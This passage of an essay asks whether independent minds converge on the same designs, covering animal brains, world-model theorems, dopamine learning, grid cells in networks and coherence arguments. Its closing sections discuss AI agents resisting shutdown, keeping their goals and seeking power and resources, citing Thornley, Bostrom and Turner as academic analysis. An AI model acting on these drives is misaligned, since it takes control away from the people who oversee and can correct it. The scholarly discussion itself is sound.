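So a large centre for learning seems to recur in much more distantly related animals than any particular wiring does. Even these centres did not evolve fully independently, because squid and vertebrate embryos both switch on Pax-6, the eye gene they inherited, in the front of the developing brain as well as in the eye.

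### Is there one intelligence to converge on?

Barton and Barrett think much of this research starts from a mistake. Comparative psychologists tend to treat thinking as a program that could run on many kinds of brain, with eyes and limbs as mere input and output devices. They then ask how much memory, planning or self-control each species has, and try to correct for differences in its body. But psychologists drew up this list of abilities by studying people, and early AI researchers reinforced it by trying to reproduce human reasoning. For example, people ask whether crows are "feathered apes", but they don't use crows as the standard for judging apes.

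Barton and Barrett argue that an animal's senses and movements are part of how it thinks, so there is no separate thinking faculty to compare. Brain anatomy partly supports this view. The primary visual cortex, the first part of the neocortex to process images, is about half as large in macaques as in humans. Later visual areas, which also help with attention, working memory and number, are only 14 percent as large in macaques. Much of the apparent growth in the "thinking" parts of the human brain is therefore growth in areas that also process images.

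Bodies also affect performance. When experimenters showed sleight-of-hand tricks to three species of primate, how well each species predicted the outcome depended on whether it had opposable thumbs. This is good evidence that anatomy affects predictions about what hands will do, but it doesn't show that anatomy affects memory for where food is. The objection is weaker for abilities that seem to depend less on a particular limb.

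Octopus intelligence probably evolved for different reasons than the intelligence of apes and crows. A popular explanation for large brains in apes and crows is that long-lived, sociable animals need them. But octopuses are mostly solitary and die young, and brain size in cephalopods doesn't vary with how social a species is. This is a reason to doubt that octopuses have the same kind of intelligence as apes and crows.

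Barton and Barrett accept that convergence occurs, but they deny that similar behaviour implies similar internal processes. They agree that many animals face common problems, such as putting actions in the right order to get a reward. They also point out that complex, centralized brains evolved separately in vertebrates, cephalopods and arthropods, and that all three lineages contain animals that move in complex ways.

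The opposing case is that some computations recur because mathematics leaves few alternatives. Solé and Seoane (2022), in *Evolution of Brains and Computers*, made it three years before Barton and Barrett wrote. Their first example is the threshold unit, a simplified neuron that fires when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds some value θ:

fires if Σⱼ *w*ⱼ*s*ⱼ > θ.

Here *s*ⱼ is 1 if input *j* is active and 0 if not, and the weight *w*ⱼ is positive for an excitatory connection and negative for an inhibitory one. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed in the 1940s that networks of such units can carry out any logical operation. Genes that switch one another on and off inside a cell respond to thresholds in a similar way, although the chemistry is quite different. But because these units are so general, we can infer little about what a given brain will compute from the fact that it uses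 them, so this evidence supports convergence on components more than on abilities.

Their second example is vision, where both animals and artificial networks detect edges first and then assemble them into shapes. Engineers partly copied this arrangement from the brain, which weakens the comparison. A statistical analysis of natural images is better evidence, because it found that edge detectors pick out the simplest and most noticeable features of the images. Detecting edges first might therefore help any creature that sees by light. It might not help a bat hunting by echo, so this kind of convergence depends on the senses, much as Barton and Barrett would expect.

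Wiring is the third. In both brains and computer chips, the number of connections *C* between a block of *N* units and everything outside it follows Rent's rule,

*C* = *k* × *N*^*p*,

where *k* is the average number of connections per unit and *p* lies between 0 and 1. If *p* were 0.75, a block of 10,000 units would have only 1,000 times as many outside connections as a single unit. Keeping most connections local saves space and material, so this is Minsky's argument from limited resources with measurements behind it, and it requires no particular body.

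The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because general principles such as local wiring and early edge detection can recur while the abilities built on them differ between species. To test whether ravens and apes share a way of planning, comparing their mistakes would be better than comparing their success rates. Two unrelated processes could both give the right answer, but they would be less likely to start failing at the same delays or with the same kinds of distraction.

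### Would technology evolve again?

Gould's claim that a replay of evolution would not produce humans came from the Burgess Shale, a Canadian fossil bed about 500 million years old. It preserves many strange animals whose lineages died out. Gould saw no sign that the survivors were better designed, and concluded that a slightly different set of winners would have led to an unrecognizable world.

Simon Conway Morris, a palaeontologist who had described many of those fossils, drew the opposite lesson from the history of life as a whole. Eyes, flight and large brains have evolved so often that he thinks evolution repeatedly produces the same few solutions, and would eventually produce something like a human. His book *Life's Solution* (2003) is subtitled "Inevitable Humans in a Lonely Universe" because he also thinks suitable planets are rare.

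In *The Cosmic Zoo*, Bains and Schulze-Makuch (2016) agree with Gould that humans would probably not evolve again, but argue that the functions found in complex animals probably would. Image-forming vision, for example, has evolved at least ten times, and the vertebrate eye is just one result. They distinguish three ways an innovation might come about, each of which should leave a different record.

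| Model | How the innovation comes about | Expected record |
|---|---|---|
| Critical path | It follows once certain slow preconditions are in place | Repeated, by similar means |
| Many paths | Chance picks the route, but many routes work | Repeated, by different means |
| Random walk | It needs a very unlikely event or series of events | Usually only once |

The circuits of birds and mammals fit the many-paths model, since similar layouts came from different regions and different neurons. Technological intelligence arose once on Earth, as the random-walk model would predict, but what Bains and Schulze-Makuch call "pulling up the ladder" could also explain this. A likely innovation may still happen only once, because the first species to achieve it changes the world so much that no other can follow. Humans now occupy most of the planet, so a second technological species would have trouble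 emerging.

Many of the abilities that make up human-like intelligence are common in other animals. Arold (2021), in *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor*, notes that biologists have recorded tool use in 104 bird species, and that young songbirds learn songs from adults in a way that resembles how babies learn to speak. The rare event may have been the combination of all these abilities in one animal. Arold suggests instead that human-like intelligence is usually a disadvantage, partly because the emotional and social complexity it requires is itself harmful, so natural selection seldom keeps it. The essay is speculative, and it is hard to tell these explanations apart when human-like intelligence is known to have evolved only once.

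That one success is also a biased sample. Suppose technological intelligence arises either on one in ten planets with life or on one in a billion. If we picked a planet at random and found technology there, the first figure would become 100 million times more likely relative to the second. But we did not pick Earth at random. Anyone able to ask the question lives on a planet where such intelligence evolved, whichever figure is right, so finding it at home does not favour either. (Some philosophers would count the existence of any observers as evidence for the higher figure, but that rule is controversial.)

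This bias affects the evidence from crows and octopuses much less, because they are not our ancestors and we would probably exist even if no crow had ever used a tool. Abilities that evolved outside our own lineage are therefore a better guide to what evolution tends to produce than the steps that led to us. They are not direct evidence about the last step, from using tools to building telescopes. The best evidence about that step may be that we have found no sign of anyone else's technology in the sky. Bains and Schulze-Makuch infer that technology arises on only a small fraction of habitable planets, but we can't tell from the lack of signs whether the hard part is technology, complex animals or life itself.

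## World models and learning signals

To build telescopes, a species has to carry out long plans in which each step depends on the results of earlier ones. If that ability requires certain internal parts, any mind with the ability should have them, whatever its history. *Selection Theorems* (Wentworth, 2021) defines a selection theorem as a result of the form "whatever passes this selection must contain this structure". The selection might be natural selection, the training of a neural network or competition for profit. A selection theorem can describe just part of an agent, for example by establishing that the agent has a world model while leaving open what it wants.

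### The good regulator

Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must match the system it regulates. They concluded that making a model is necessary.

A thermostat illustrates what Conant and Ashby actually proved. The outdoor temperature is the state of the system, and the thermostat chooses a heater setting. Together these determine the room temperature. Conant and Ashby count the regulator as successful if the entropy of the room temperature is as low as possible, meaning that the room temperature is as predictable as possible. If the thermostat sometimes responds to the same outdoor temperature in two ways that lead to different room temperatures, it could make the room temperature more predictable by always choosing the response that leads to whichever of the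 two is more common overall. The best regulator without needless complexity therefore has exactly one response to each state, and Conant and Ashby call this rule a model.

That is a very weak sense of "model". If a building is so well insulated that one heater setting works in all weathers, the best thermostat keeps the heater at that setting, and this constant response still counts as a model. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth calls the original paper's title and summary perhaps the most misleading he has seen in mathematics. Researchers in artificial life have built many simple agents that do their tasks with no apparent internal model. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour doesn't need one, because an agent can keep sensing the world directly.

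### What long plans reveal

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a stronger result. They assume that the agent's world has a finite number of states, that the agent always knows which state it is in, and that it can get from any state to any other. The agent has at least two actions, and each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. A world model here is a table of these probabilities that is accurate to within a known error.

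The simplest goal is to reach a certain state, either at the next step or eventually. Goals can be joined in sequence, and the number of goals in the sequence is the depth, *n*. They can also be joined as alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a series of operations or find an engineer and report the fault.

Richens and colleagues assume only that the agent is fairly competent. For every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success must be at least (1 − *δ*) times the best chance any agent could have, a condition called a regret bound. If *δ* is 0.1 and the best possible agent would achieve a goal half the time, this agent must achieve it at least 45 percent of the time. The proof makes no assumptions about how the agent learned or what is inside it.

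An observer can then work out the probabilities by offering the agent choices. Suppose a sticky valve opens 70 percent of the time when the agent turns it. The observer gives the agent ten attempts and lets it aim for either "the valve opens at most *r* times" or "it opens more than *r* times". The agent's actions show which it has chosen. The valve has a 65 percent chance of opening more than six times, but only a 38 percent chance of opening more than seven times. The best agent therefore aims for "more than *r*" when *r* is 6 and switches to "at most *r*" when *r* is 7. From the switch alone, the observer can infer that the valve opens between about 64 and 74 percent of the time. With 100 attempts, the range narrows to between 69.4 and 70.4 percent.

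Repeating this for every state, action and outcome fills in the whole table. An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, which makes the estimates less precise. If the true probability is *P*, the theorem guarantees that the error is at most

√[ 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) ].

For a probability of 0.7, the formula gives these limits:

| Agent's success relative to the best possible | Depth 11 | Depth 101 | Depth 10,001 |
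|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.20 | 0.065 | 0.0065 |
| At least 50% | 0.29 | 0.092 | 0.0092 |
| At least 10% | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.020 |

Even an agent that does poorly by this standard must have an accurate model if its goals are deep enough. For almost perfect agents, the error shrinks faster, roughly in proportion to 1/*n*. But the guarantee is weak for rare events. For an event that happens once in a thousand tries, the model of a perfect agent with goals of depth 101 could be wrong by 0.0045, more than four times the true probability. Two civilizations could therefore disagree widely about rare disasters even if they agree closely about what usually happens.

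Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a random world with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption, but the method still recovered the probabilities with low average error. As the agents learned to handle deeper goals, the error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, as in the formula.

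### Agents that look one step ahead

The formula gives no useful limit at depth 1, where an agent must achieve each goal with its next action. In a second theorem, Richens and colleagues prove that no method can narrow down any single probability from the choices of such an agent, even a perfect one. The agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. If it chooses valve A over valve B, A might open 90 percent of the time and B 20 percent, or A 2 percent and B 1 percent.

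This helps reconcile the theorem with Brooks's view. Reflexes and thermostats can work well without a model because they deal only with what comes next. An agent needs a world model when it has to handle many different multi-step goals, which an animal with a few fixed routines may never have to do.

### A model without a module

The theorem shows that the agent's choices contain the information in a world model. It doesn't show that the agent stores the model in a separate part or uses one to plan. Similarly, Bob's records of every molecule in a gas contained the temperature, whether or not he calculated it.

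Engineers have built agents both with and without a separate world model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that even a policy, the rule an agent uses to choose actions, can be viewed as implicitly containing a model. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites the theorem as a reason to train language models to predict the results of their actions. It explores one design with a separate world model and another in which a single system both predicts and acts. Civilizations therefore seem more likely to converge on what the model contains than on whether it is a separate component.

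The theorem doesn't require shared ancestry, so it applies to aliens as well as to us, but it has limits. Like Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, it takes the division of the world into states as given. The original proof also requires the agent to see the whole state, though *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that see only part of it. An agent can also achieve its goals without knowing everything about causes. For example, if two gauges always move at the same moment, the table of probabilities can be the same whichever one drives the other. An earlier theorem by Richens and Tom Everitt shows that an agent needs causal knowledge if it has to adapt to many changes in its environment. A civilization that had only acted in one stable setting might never acquire this knowledge.

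Richens and colleagues also suggest a simple origin for abilities such as imagination and reasoning about others, which biologists often attribute to complex societies or uncertain food supplies. An animal that faces varied navigation problems, where a mistake can kill it, must solve them on the first try. That requires a world model, which could also support the other abilities. This explanation would fit the octopus, which is clever but mostly solitary. But the theorem shows only what such an animal would need, not that any animal's ancestors faced these problems or that a world model would lead to imagination.

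### Learning from surprise

An agent that starts without an accurate model has to learn by correcting its predictions. One widely used method, temporal-difference learning, adjusts a prediction in proportion to its error. Suppose an animal expects a reward of 2 after a light comes on and receives 3. The error is 3 − 2 = 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new expectation is 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.1. If the reward is 3 again, the error is 0.9 and the expectation rises to 2.19. The corrections shrink as the expectation approaches 3.

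Rewards often come long after the events that predict them, so the full method also counts expected future reward:

error = reward + *γ* × (value of the next state) − (value of the current state).

Here *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that gives less weight to later rewards. Suppose a tone comes before the light, the tone's value is still 0 and *γ* is 1. When the light comes on, the animal has no reward yet but now expects 2.19, so the error is 2.19 and the tone's value rises to about 0.22. After enough repetitions, the tone predicts the reward as well as the light does.

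The firing of dopamine neurons in the mammalian midbrain behaves much like this error. When a monkey gets an unexpected drop of juice, the neurons fire a burst. Once a light reliably predicts the juice, they respond to the light and not to the juice, and if the juice doesn't come, their firing drops below its usual rate. *Reward and value coding by dopamine neurons in non-human primates* cites more than a dozen studies in support of this account and argues that the signal's form strongly suggests it has a role in learning.

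However, dopamine neurons do not all signal the same thing. *Models of heterogeneous dopamine signaling in an insect learning and memory center* points out that, in both vertebrates and invertebrates, their activity also reflects other things and varies between groups of neurons. *Reward Bases* reports that some respond more to errors about one type of reward than about another. An animal with separate error signals for food and water could change its priorities when thirsty without relearning everything.

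### Do insects learn the same way?

Psychologists use an effect called blocking to test whether an animal learns from prediction errors. The animal first learns that smell X predicts a reward of 3. The experimenter then presents X together with a new smell, Y, and gives the same reward. If the animal compares the reward with its total expectation, the error is 3 − 3 = 0, so it learns nothing about Y. If it learned about each smell separately, it would come to expect a reward from Y too.

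Crickets show blocking when they learn to associate smells with water. In *Roles of dopamine neurons in mediating the prediction error in aversive learning in insects*, Terao and Mizunami (2017) found that they also show it when salt water is the punishment. They found auto-blocking too, a related effect that had supported the prediction-error account over its rivals in their earlier experiments with rewards.

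But crickets seem to use a different chemical for reward. *Roles of Octopamine and Dopamine Neurons for Mediating Appetitive and Aversive Signals* (Mizunami and Matsumoto, 2017) reports that drugs that block octopamine, the invertebrate counterpart of noradrenaline, impair learning from reward, while drugs that block dopamine impair learning from punishment. Experiments with genetically altered crickets also found that a dopamine receptor is necessary for punishment learning but not for reward learning. In fruit flies, however, dopamine neurons convey the reward of sugar, according to *Presynaptic inhibition of dopamine neurons controls optimistic bias*.

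Octopamine appears to signal reward in honeybees as well. *Knockout crickets for the study of learning and memory* therefore suggests that the ancestors of fruit flies switched from octopamine to dopamine, but says biologists need to study moths, cockroaches and other species to check this.

It is less clear whether flies compute prediction errors. *Reward expectations direct learning and drive operant matching in Drosophila* found that flies' learning depends on how much reward they expect, but did not establish how the brain calculates this expectation. In earlier models of the fly's learning centre, dopamine neurons signalled the reward itself. In *Learning with reinforcement prediction errors in a model of the Drosophila mushroom body*, Bennett, Philippides and Nowotny (2021) propose that these neurons signal the prediction error, using feedback from the neurons that predict reward. Their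 model reproduces many experimental results and can learn from errors without showing blocking, so failing to find blocking in an animal doesn't rule out this kind of learning.

The chemistry is at least partly inherited. Dopamine receptors are older than the lineage that led to vertebrates, according to *The Sensitivity of the Crayfish Reward System to Mammalian Drugs of Abuse*. Dopamine helps distantly related animals choose actions, direct attention and respond to rewards. *A role for dopamine in the peripheral sensory processing of a gastropod mollusc* takes this as a sign that it had similar functions in their common ancestor. *Insects Provide Unique Systems to Investigate How Early-Life Experience Alters the Brain and Behavior* calls the origin of the similarities between insect and vertebrate brains controversial.

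If flies did switch the chemical that carries the reward signal, that would suggest the signal is useful whatever carries it, but not that it originated more than once. The algorithm in AI systems isn't an independent case either, because it developed partly from psychologists' theories of animal learning. The stronger reason to expect learning from errors elsewhere is mathematical, because a learner that should stop adjusting once its predictions are right needs some signal that disappears at that point. This argument doesn't require dopamine or a single signal for every kind of reward.

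### Grid cells in rats and in networks

Animals also have to keep track of where they are. In 2005 researchers found neurons in rats that each fire when the animal reaches any point on a hexagonal lattice covering the floor. These grid cells seem to help the animal work out its position by adding up its own movements, a process called path integration. Biologists have since found grid cells in mice and bats, and signs of similar activity in people. These species are all mammals, so they may have inherited grid cells from a common ancestor. An artificial network that developed grid cells without being designed to would be a more independent case.

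In 2018, Cueva and Wei trained networks to work out their position from their velocity, a task called path integration, and found units that fired in grid-like patterns, though the grids were often square. The same year, Banino and colleagues trained a larger system and reported hexagonal grids. Several later papers concluded that grid cells arise naturally in networks that learn path integration.

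Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete tested this in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022) by training more than 11,000 networks. Most learned to track their position to within 10 centimetres in a simulated square room 2.2 metres wide. Few developed anything like grid cells, even though the researchers concentrated on settings that had produced grids before and counted a network as a possible success if even one unit passed the test.

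The result depended on how the networks had to report their position. Some gave coordinates, while others had many output units, each most active at one place in the room, like the place cells in a mammal's hippocampus. Grids did not form when a unit's activity simply fell with distance from its preferred place. They formed only when each unit also had a ring of inhibition around that place, and only for some shapes of ring. The width the programmer chose for each unit's active area set the spacing of the grid. The areas where real place cells fire vary in size and have no known inhibitory ring. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the output units more realistic variety, the networks tracked position just as well but the grids disappeared.

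### The defenders' reply

In *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023) agree that the 2018 results were flawed. They found that Banino's units were no more grid-like than smoothed random noise. But they argue that hexagonal grids appear reliably when the outputs have inhibitory surrounds and the units' activity, like a neuron's firing rate, cannot be negative.

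They also explain why. An inhibitory ring at a fixed distance favours patterns that repeat at a particular spacing. Adding three sets of waves with that spacing, each at 60 degrees to the next, produces a hexagonal lattice, and the requirement that activity can't be negative favours this combination over square or irregular ones. Sorscher and colleagues obtained hexagonal grids in three very different networks. One of these didn't do path integration, which makes the theory more general but also shows that the outputs can produce grids without any need to track movement.

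The defenders replied that their theory already explained the failures, and they released code in which outputs without inhibitory rings produced grids, according to *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023). The critics found that these grids were square and depended on switching off half the units in one layer at random during training. Without this step, the network produced no grids but still tracked its position well.

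Dorrell and Whittington (2026), who have also proposed their own theory of grid cells, argue in their review *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* that path integration is necessary but not sufficient to explain grid cells. Real grid cells come in modules, groups of cells that share the same lattice, shifted by different amounts. If one cell is active and the animal takes a step north, the same neighbouring cell should become active next, wherever in the room the animal is. One simple rule can therefore update the whole map. This arrangement is wasteful if its only purpose is to record position, because every cell in the module repeats its activity at the same intervals.

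The best code also depends on how flexibly the rest of the brain can read it. When there are too few neurons to give every place its own, Dorrell and Whittington find these solutions:

| What the code has to do | Simple (linear) reading | Flexible (nonlinear) reading |
|---|---|---|
| Record position | Place cells | Cells that each fire at several scattered places |
| Record position and track movement | One module of grid cells | Several modules of grid cells |

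When neurons are plentiful, ordinary place cells are best in every case. A machine with far more units than it needs, or with units whose activations can be negative, would therefore gain less from developing grids.

Schaeffer and other critics have since trained a network to keep different places distinct, preserve short distances and use little capacity. It develops several modules without a position output, which Dorrell and Whittington regard as strong support for their view. But several mismatches remain. No trained network yet updates its position as the brain seems to, using cells that respond to both place and direction. Sorscher and colleagues found that removing grid units damaged their network's tracking, while others found networks that could track position without them. And most theories predict that grid cells will fire in a regular lattice in three-dimensional space, but real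 grid cells fire at irregularly scattered points.

### When researchers know the answer

Schaeffer and colleagues doubt that anyone would have predicted grid cells from these networks if biologists hadn't already found them. Researchers can, without meaning to mislead anyone, try different outputs, penalties and types of unit until the result resembles grid cells, and then report that the pattern emerged from the network on its own. Even the more recent list of requirements came from people who knew what grid cells look like, although mathematical arguments supported several of them.

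Matching brain recordings doesn't solve this problem. Sorscher and colleagues tested how well various models predicted neural activity in the brain region that contains grid cells. Their network did almost as well as recordings from another animal, but so did random patterns with the same basic statistics. Good predictions were therefore weak evidence that the network worked like the brain.

Nearly all of the 11,000 networks did learn the more basic skill of estimating their own position. Schaeffer and colleagues expect this kind of similarity to be common. Any system that finds ripe apples in colour photographs will need some internal representation of round red objects, but there are many ways to spread that representation across individual units. For the same reason, independent minds that navigate are much more likely to all estimate their position than to all store it in a hexagonal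 pattern.

The sense of direction is a fairer test, because the theory came first. In the 1990s theorists proposed that animals track their heading with a ring of neurons, in which a bump of activity moves around the ring as the animal turns. Biologists later found such a ring in the brain of the fruit fly.

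## Coherent preferences and shared subgoals

An agent with an accurate world model can predict the results of its actions, but it still needs preferences to choose an action. Agents that want different things can have preferences with the same structure. A machine that manages one city's water might prefer the cleanest possible water and another city's machine the most water, yet both might rank every outcome on a single scale. Many writers on AI have argued that all capable agents will end up with such a scale, because agents without one waste resources. If so, this part of an agent's design would recur in every civilization, whatever its agents want.

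### Paying to go in circles

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It owns A and some coins. A trader offers C in exchange for A and one coin, and the agent accepts because C is worth more to it than A and a coin. The trader then offers B for C and another coin, and finally A for B and a third coin. The agent accepts both times. It now owns A again but has three fewer coins. Philosophers call this a money pump because the trader can repeat it until the coins run out.

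Circular preferences can harm an agent even when no trader exploits them. An animal that always preferred the next of three feeding grounds to the one it was in would keep walking in a circle and waste energy.

An agent that knows all three offers in advance can work out that accepting B will lead it straight back to A, which it likes less than C, so it will stop at C after paying once. Philosophers have designed more elaborate pumps meant to work even on agents with this foresight.

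### The axioms behind a single scale

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out exactly which preferences fit on a single scale. Their theorem is about lotteries, which are sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each. It has four axioms:

- **Completeness.** For any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
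- **Transitivity.** If the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Independence.** If the agent prefers X to Y, it still prefers X after we mix the same chance of some third lottery into both.
- **Continuity.** If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse than Y.

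An agent satisfies all four if and only if we can give each outcome a number, called its utility, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility. Suppose a full reservoir has a utility of 10, a half-full one 6 and an empty one 0. The agent would rather have a half-full reservoir for certain than an even chance of full or empty, because the gamble's average utility is only 5. If the chance of a full reservoir rises to 70 percent, the average utility rises to 7 and the agent prefers the gamble.

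The theorem doesn't show that an agent has to satisfy the axioms. Writers on AI safety have often filled this gap with a coherence argument. They say that an agent which doesn't maximize expected utility will sometimes choose a strategy that is worse by its own standards than another available one. They conclude that advanced agents will maximize expected utility, because such agents will not make these choices.

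### Thornley's objection

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that none of the theorems usually cited for the first step supports it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem has nothing to do with losses or exploitation. The Dutch book arguments show that some agents will accept bets that guarantee a loss, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem connects avoiding bad strategies with maximizing expected utility, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

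Thornley doubts completeness more than any other axiom. If you had to choose between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album, you might prefer neither, and adding a dollar to the egg might not change that. If you were indifferent, the extra dollar would make you prefer the egg, just as it would make you prefer one of two identical piles of cash. Thornley calls a lack of preference that persists despite the dollar a preferential gap, and an agent with complete preferences has none.

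Preference gaps can also expose an agent to a money pump. Someone who owns the egg and a dollar might swap them for the album, having no preference between the two, and then swap the album for the egg alone, ending up a dollar poorer. But their preferences don't force them to make both trades. They can follow the rule of never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, they would refuse the egg alone and keep the album. Thornley shows that this rule protects an agent from every money pump for completeness. It also never requires the agent to act against its preferences, provided these are transitive where they exist and the agent knows what offers are coming.

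The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published a book in 2022 with a money pump for each of the four axioms, but his arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness. They therefore don't apply to an agent with gaps in its preferences.

Critics replied that Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly. One commenter on the essay pointed out that the cited theorems are real and do concern a kind of coherence, and thought Thornley needed a stronger case against completeness. Wentworth later proved a small theorem of the disputed type in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024). It covers a world without chance, in which the agent cares only about the state of the world at some final time.

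A more modest version of the argument survives these objections. The researcher Katja Grace treats coherence as a pressure in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). An agent that notices it is paying for trades that return it to where it started has a reason to stop, and if it doesn't, it will be at a disadvantage under natural selection or in a competitive market. This pressure clearly works against cycles in an agent's preferences, but much less clearly against gaps in them. The philosopher Christian Tarsney is also sceptical that exploitation would turn every well-optimized agent into an expected-utility maximizer, though *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) assumes that agents are maximizers in order to study what they would do.

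### A committee with vetoes

Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* describes a capable agent with gaps in its preferences as a committee choosing a pizza. One member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms, and both must agree to any change.

| Pizza | Pepperoni lover's score | Mushroom lover's score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 0 | 1 |
| Both toppings | 1 | 1 |

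The committee will swap plain cheese for any of the other pizzas, and will swap either single topping for both. But it won't swap pepperoni for mushroom, or mushroom for pepperoni. No single set of utilities produces this behaviour. Even if the two pizzas had equal utility, a penny could persuade the committee to switch. Yet nobody can pump money out of it, because it never accepts a change that lowers any member's score.

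Wentworth shows that any agent with finitely many options and no cycles in its preferences can be described as a committee whose members each maximize one utility function and hold a veto. The smallest such committee may have many members or only one, in which case the agent is an ordinary maximizer.

Financial markets are Wentworth's main example. Traders look for ways to exploit a market, so it should have few preference cycles left. But what the market buys at given prices depends on which traders are rich, and that depends on earlier trades. The market therefore has no single utility function, even if every trader has one. Wentworth suspects that human behaviour is also more like a committee's than a single maximizer's.

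The description leaves some choices open. A commenter asked what the pizza committee would do if it had no pizza and had to pick pepperoni or mushroom. Wentworth replied that the answer depends on the committee's internal workings, which can't be inferred from its preferences. Another commenter observed that the committee's behavior depended mostly on the veto. If the mushroom lover could retaliate by removing the pepperoni, the committee might end up with plain cheese, even though neither member likes it best.

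The description also does not show that an agent contains separate members. A single mind might have gaps in its preferences because it lacks information or the time to compare its options. Similarly, a world model need not be a separate part of the agent.

### Would the members make a deal?

Wentworth and David Lorell later revised the argument in *Why Not Subagents?*. A committee with vetoes avoids certain losses, but it can miss gains that every member would welcome.

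Suppose one part of a water machine works to increase supply, another works to increase purity, and each can veto the machine's actions. Tomorrow the machine will get one of two equally likely opportunities. One is to draw water from a muddy river, which adds 3 to the supply score and takes 1 from the purity score. The other is to flush the pipes, which adds 3 to purity and takes 1 from supply. If the parts wait until tomorrow to decide, one of them will block whichever opportunity arises and neither will gain anything. If they commit today to not using their vetoes, each has an expected gain of (3 − 1)/2 = 1.

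A machine that keeps this promise behaves as if it were maximizing the sum of the two scores. The more such deals its parts make, the more it resembles an agent with a single utility function. So there may still be pressure towards complete preferences, but it would come from missed gains rather than exploitation.

This pressure depends on conditions that may not hold everywhere. The parts have to foresee the opportunities and trust each other's promises, since one of them will regret the deal once it knows which opportunity came up. The deal also requires a rate of exchange between purity and supply, which the two parts' preferences don't determine. Two civilizations could therefore build machines that settle their internal conflicts efficiently but make different trade-offs.

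Designers might also want an agent's preferences to have gaps. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley proposes training AI agents to have incomplete preferences so that people can turn them off. An agent with complete preferences resists shutdown if it even slightly prefers a longer life to a shorter one, and tries to bring shutdown about if it slightly prefers the shorter one. An agent with a gap between the two could be willing to let people decide. A civilization that adopted this design would deliberately give its machines a different goal structure from the one that coherence arguments predict.

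### Subgoals that serve almost any goal

Agents with different final goals may still share subgoals. A machine designed to purify water and a machine designed to calculate digits of π both need electricity, and neither can do its job once it is switched off. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that several subgoals are useful for so many final goals that we should expect most intelligent agents to pursue them. Their lists include staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming smarter and gaining resources. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence. It would allow us to predict something about an alien machine without knowing its final goals.

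In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow points out that Bostrom's thesis combines two claims, that certain things would be useful for many goals and that they are therefore worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with many goals, but Gallow isn't trying to become one because it would take too much time and probably fail. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Thorstad adds that agents usually care about several things at once. Money would help Thorstad, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even with no risk of getting caught. Predictions that AI will take control from humanity require the still stronger claim that many agents would pursue power to that extreme.

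Philosophers also disagree about when a means "promotes" a goal. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* by Nate Sharadin considers probability-based and fit-based accounts and argues that neither kind supports the dangerous version of the thesis.

### Two doors

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) gives the best-known mathematical argument for instrumental convergence. Its central idea can be illustrated with an agent choosing between two doors. The left door leads to one outcome, and the right door leads to a choice between two others. The agent can't go back after choosing a door. We don't know what the agent wants, so we draw a reward for each of the three outcomes independently from the same distribution.

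Each outcome is equally likely to have the highest reward. Two of the three are behind the right door, so the right door is best two times in three. With nine outcomes behind the right door and one behind the left, the right door would be best nine times in ten.

We can reach the same answer without drawing anything at random. Three different rewards, say 1, 2 and 3, can be assigned to the three outcomes in six ways. The reward of 3 is behind the left door in two of them and behind the right door in four. So whatever three different rewards we start with, most ways of rearranging them favour the right door. The theorem uses "most" in this sense. If one action's possible futures include a relabelled copy of another's, at least as many rearrangements favour the action with more futures as favour the other. The theorem also requires that the agent can't reach either set of futures in some other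 way.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. In a state *s*, it equals

power(*s*) = ((1 − *γ*)/*γ*) × average of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *V*\*(*s*) is the total reward the agent can get from *s* onwards if it acts perfectly, *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now, and *γ* is the discount on later rewards. We subtract the present reward because the agent can no longer affect it, and the first factor converts a long stream of rewards into a reward per step. We average over the goals the agent might have. If each place's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one place has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. An agent that can settle in either of two places has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

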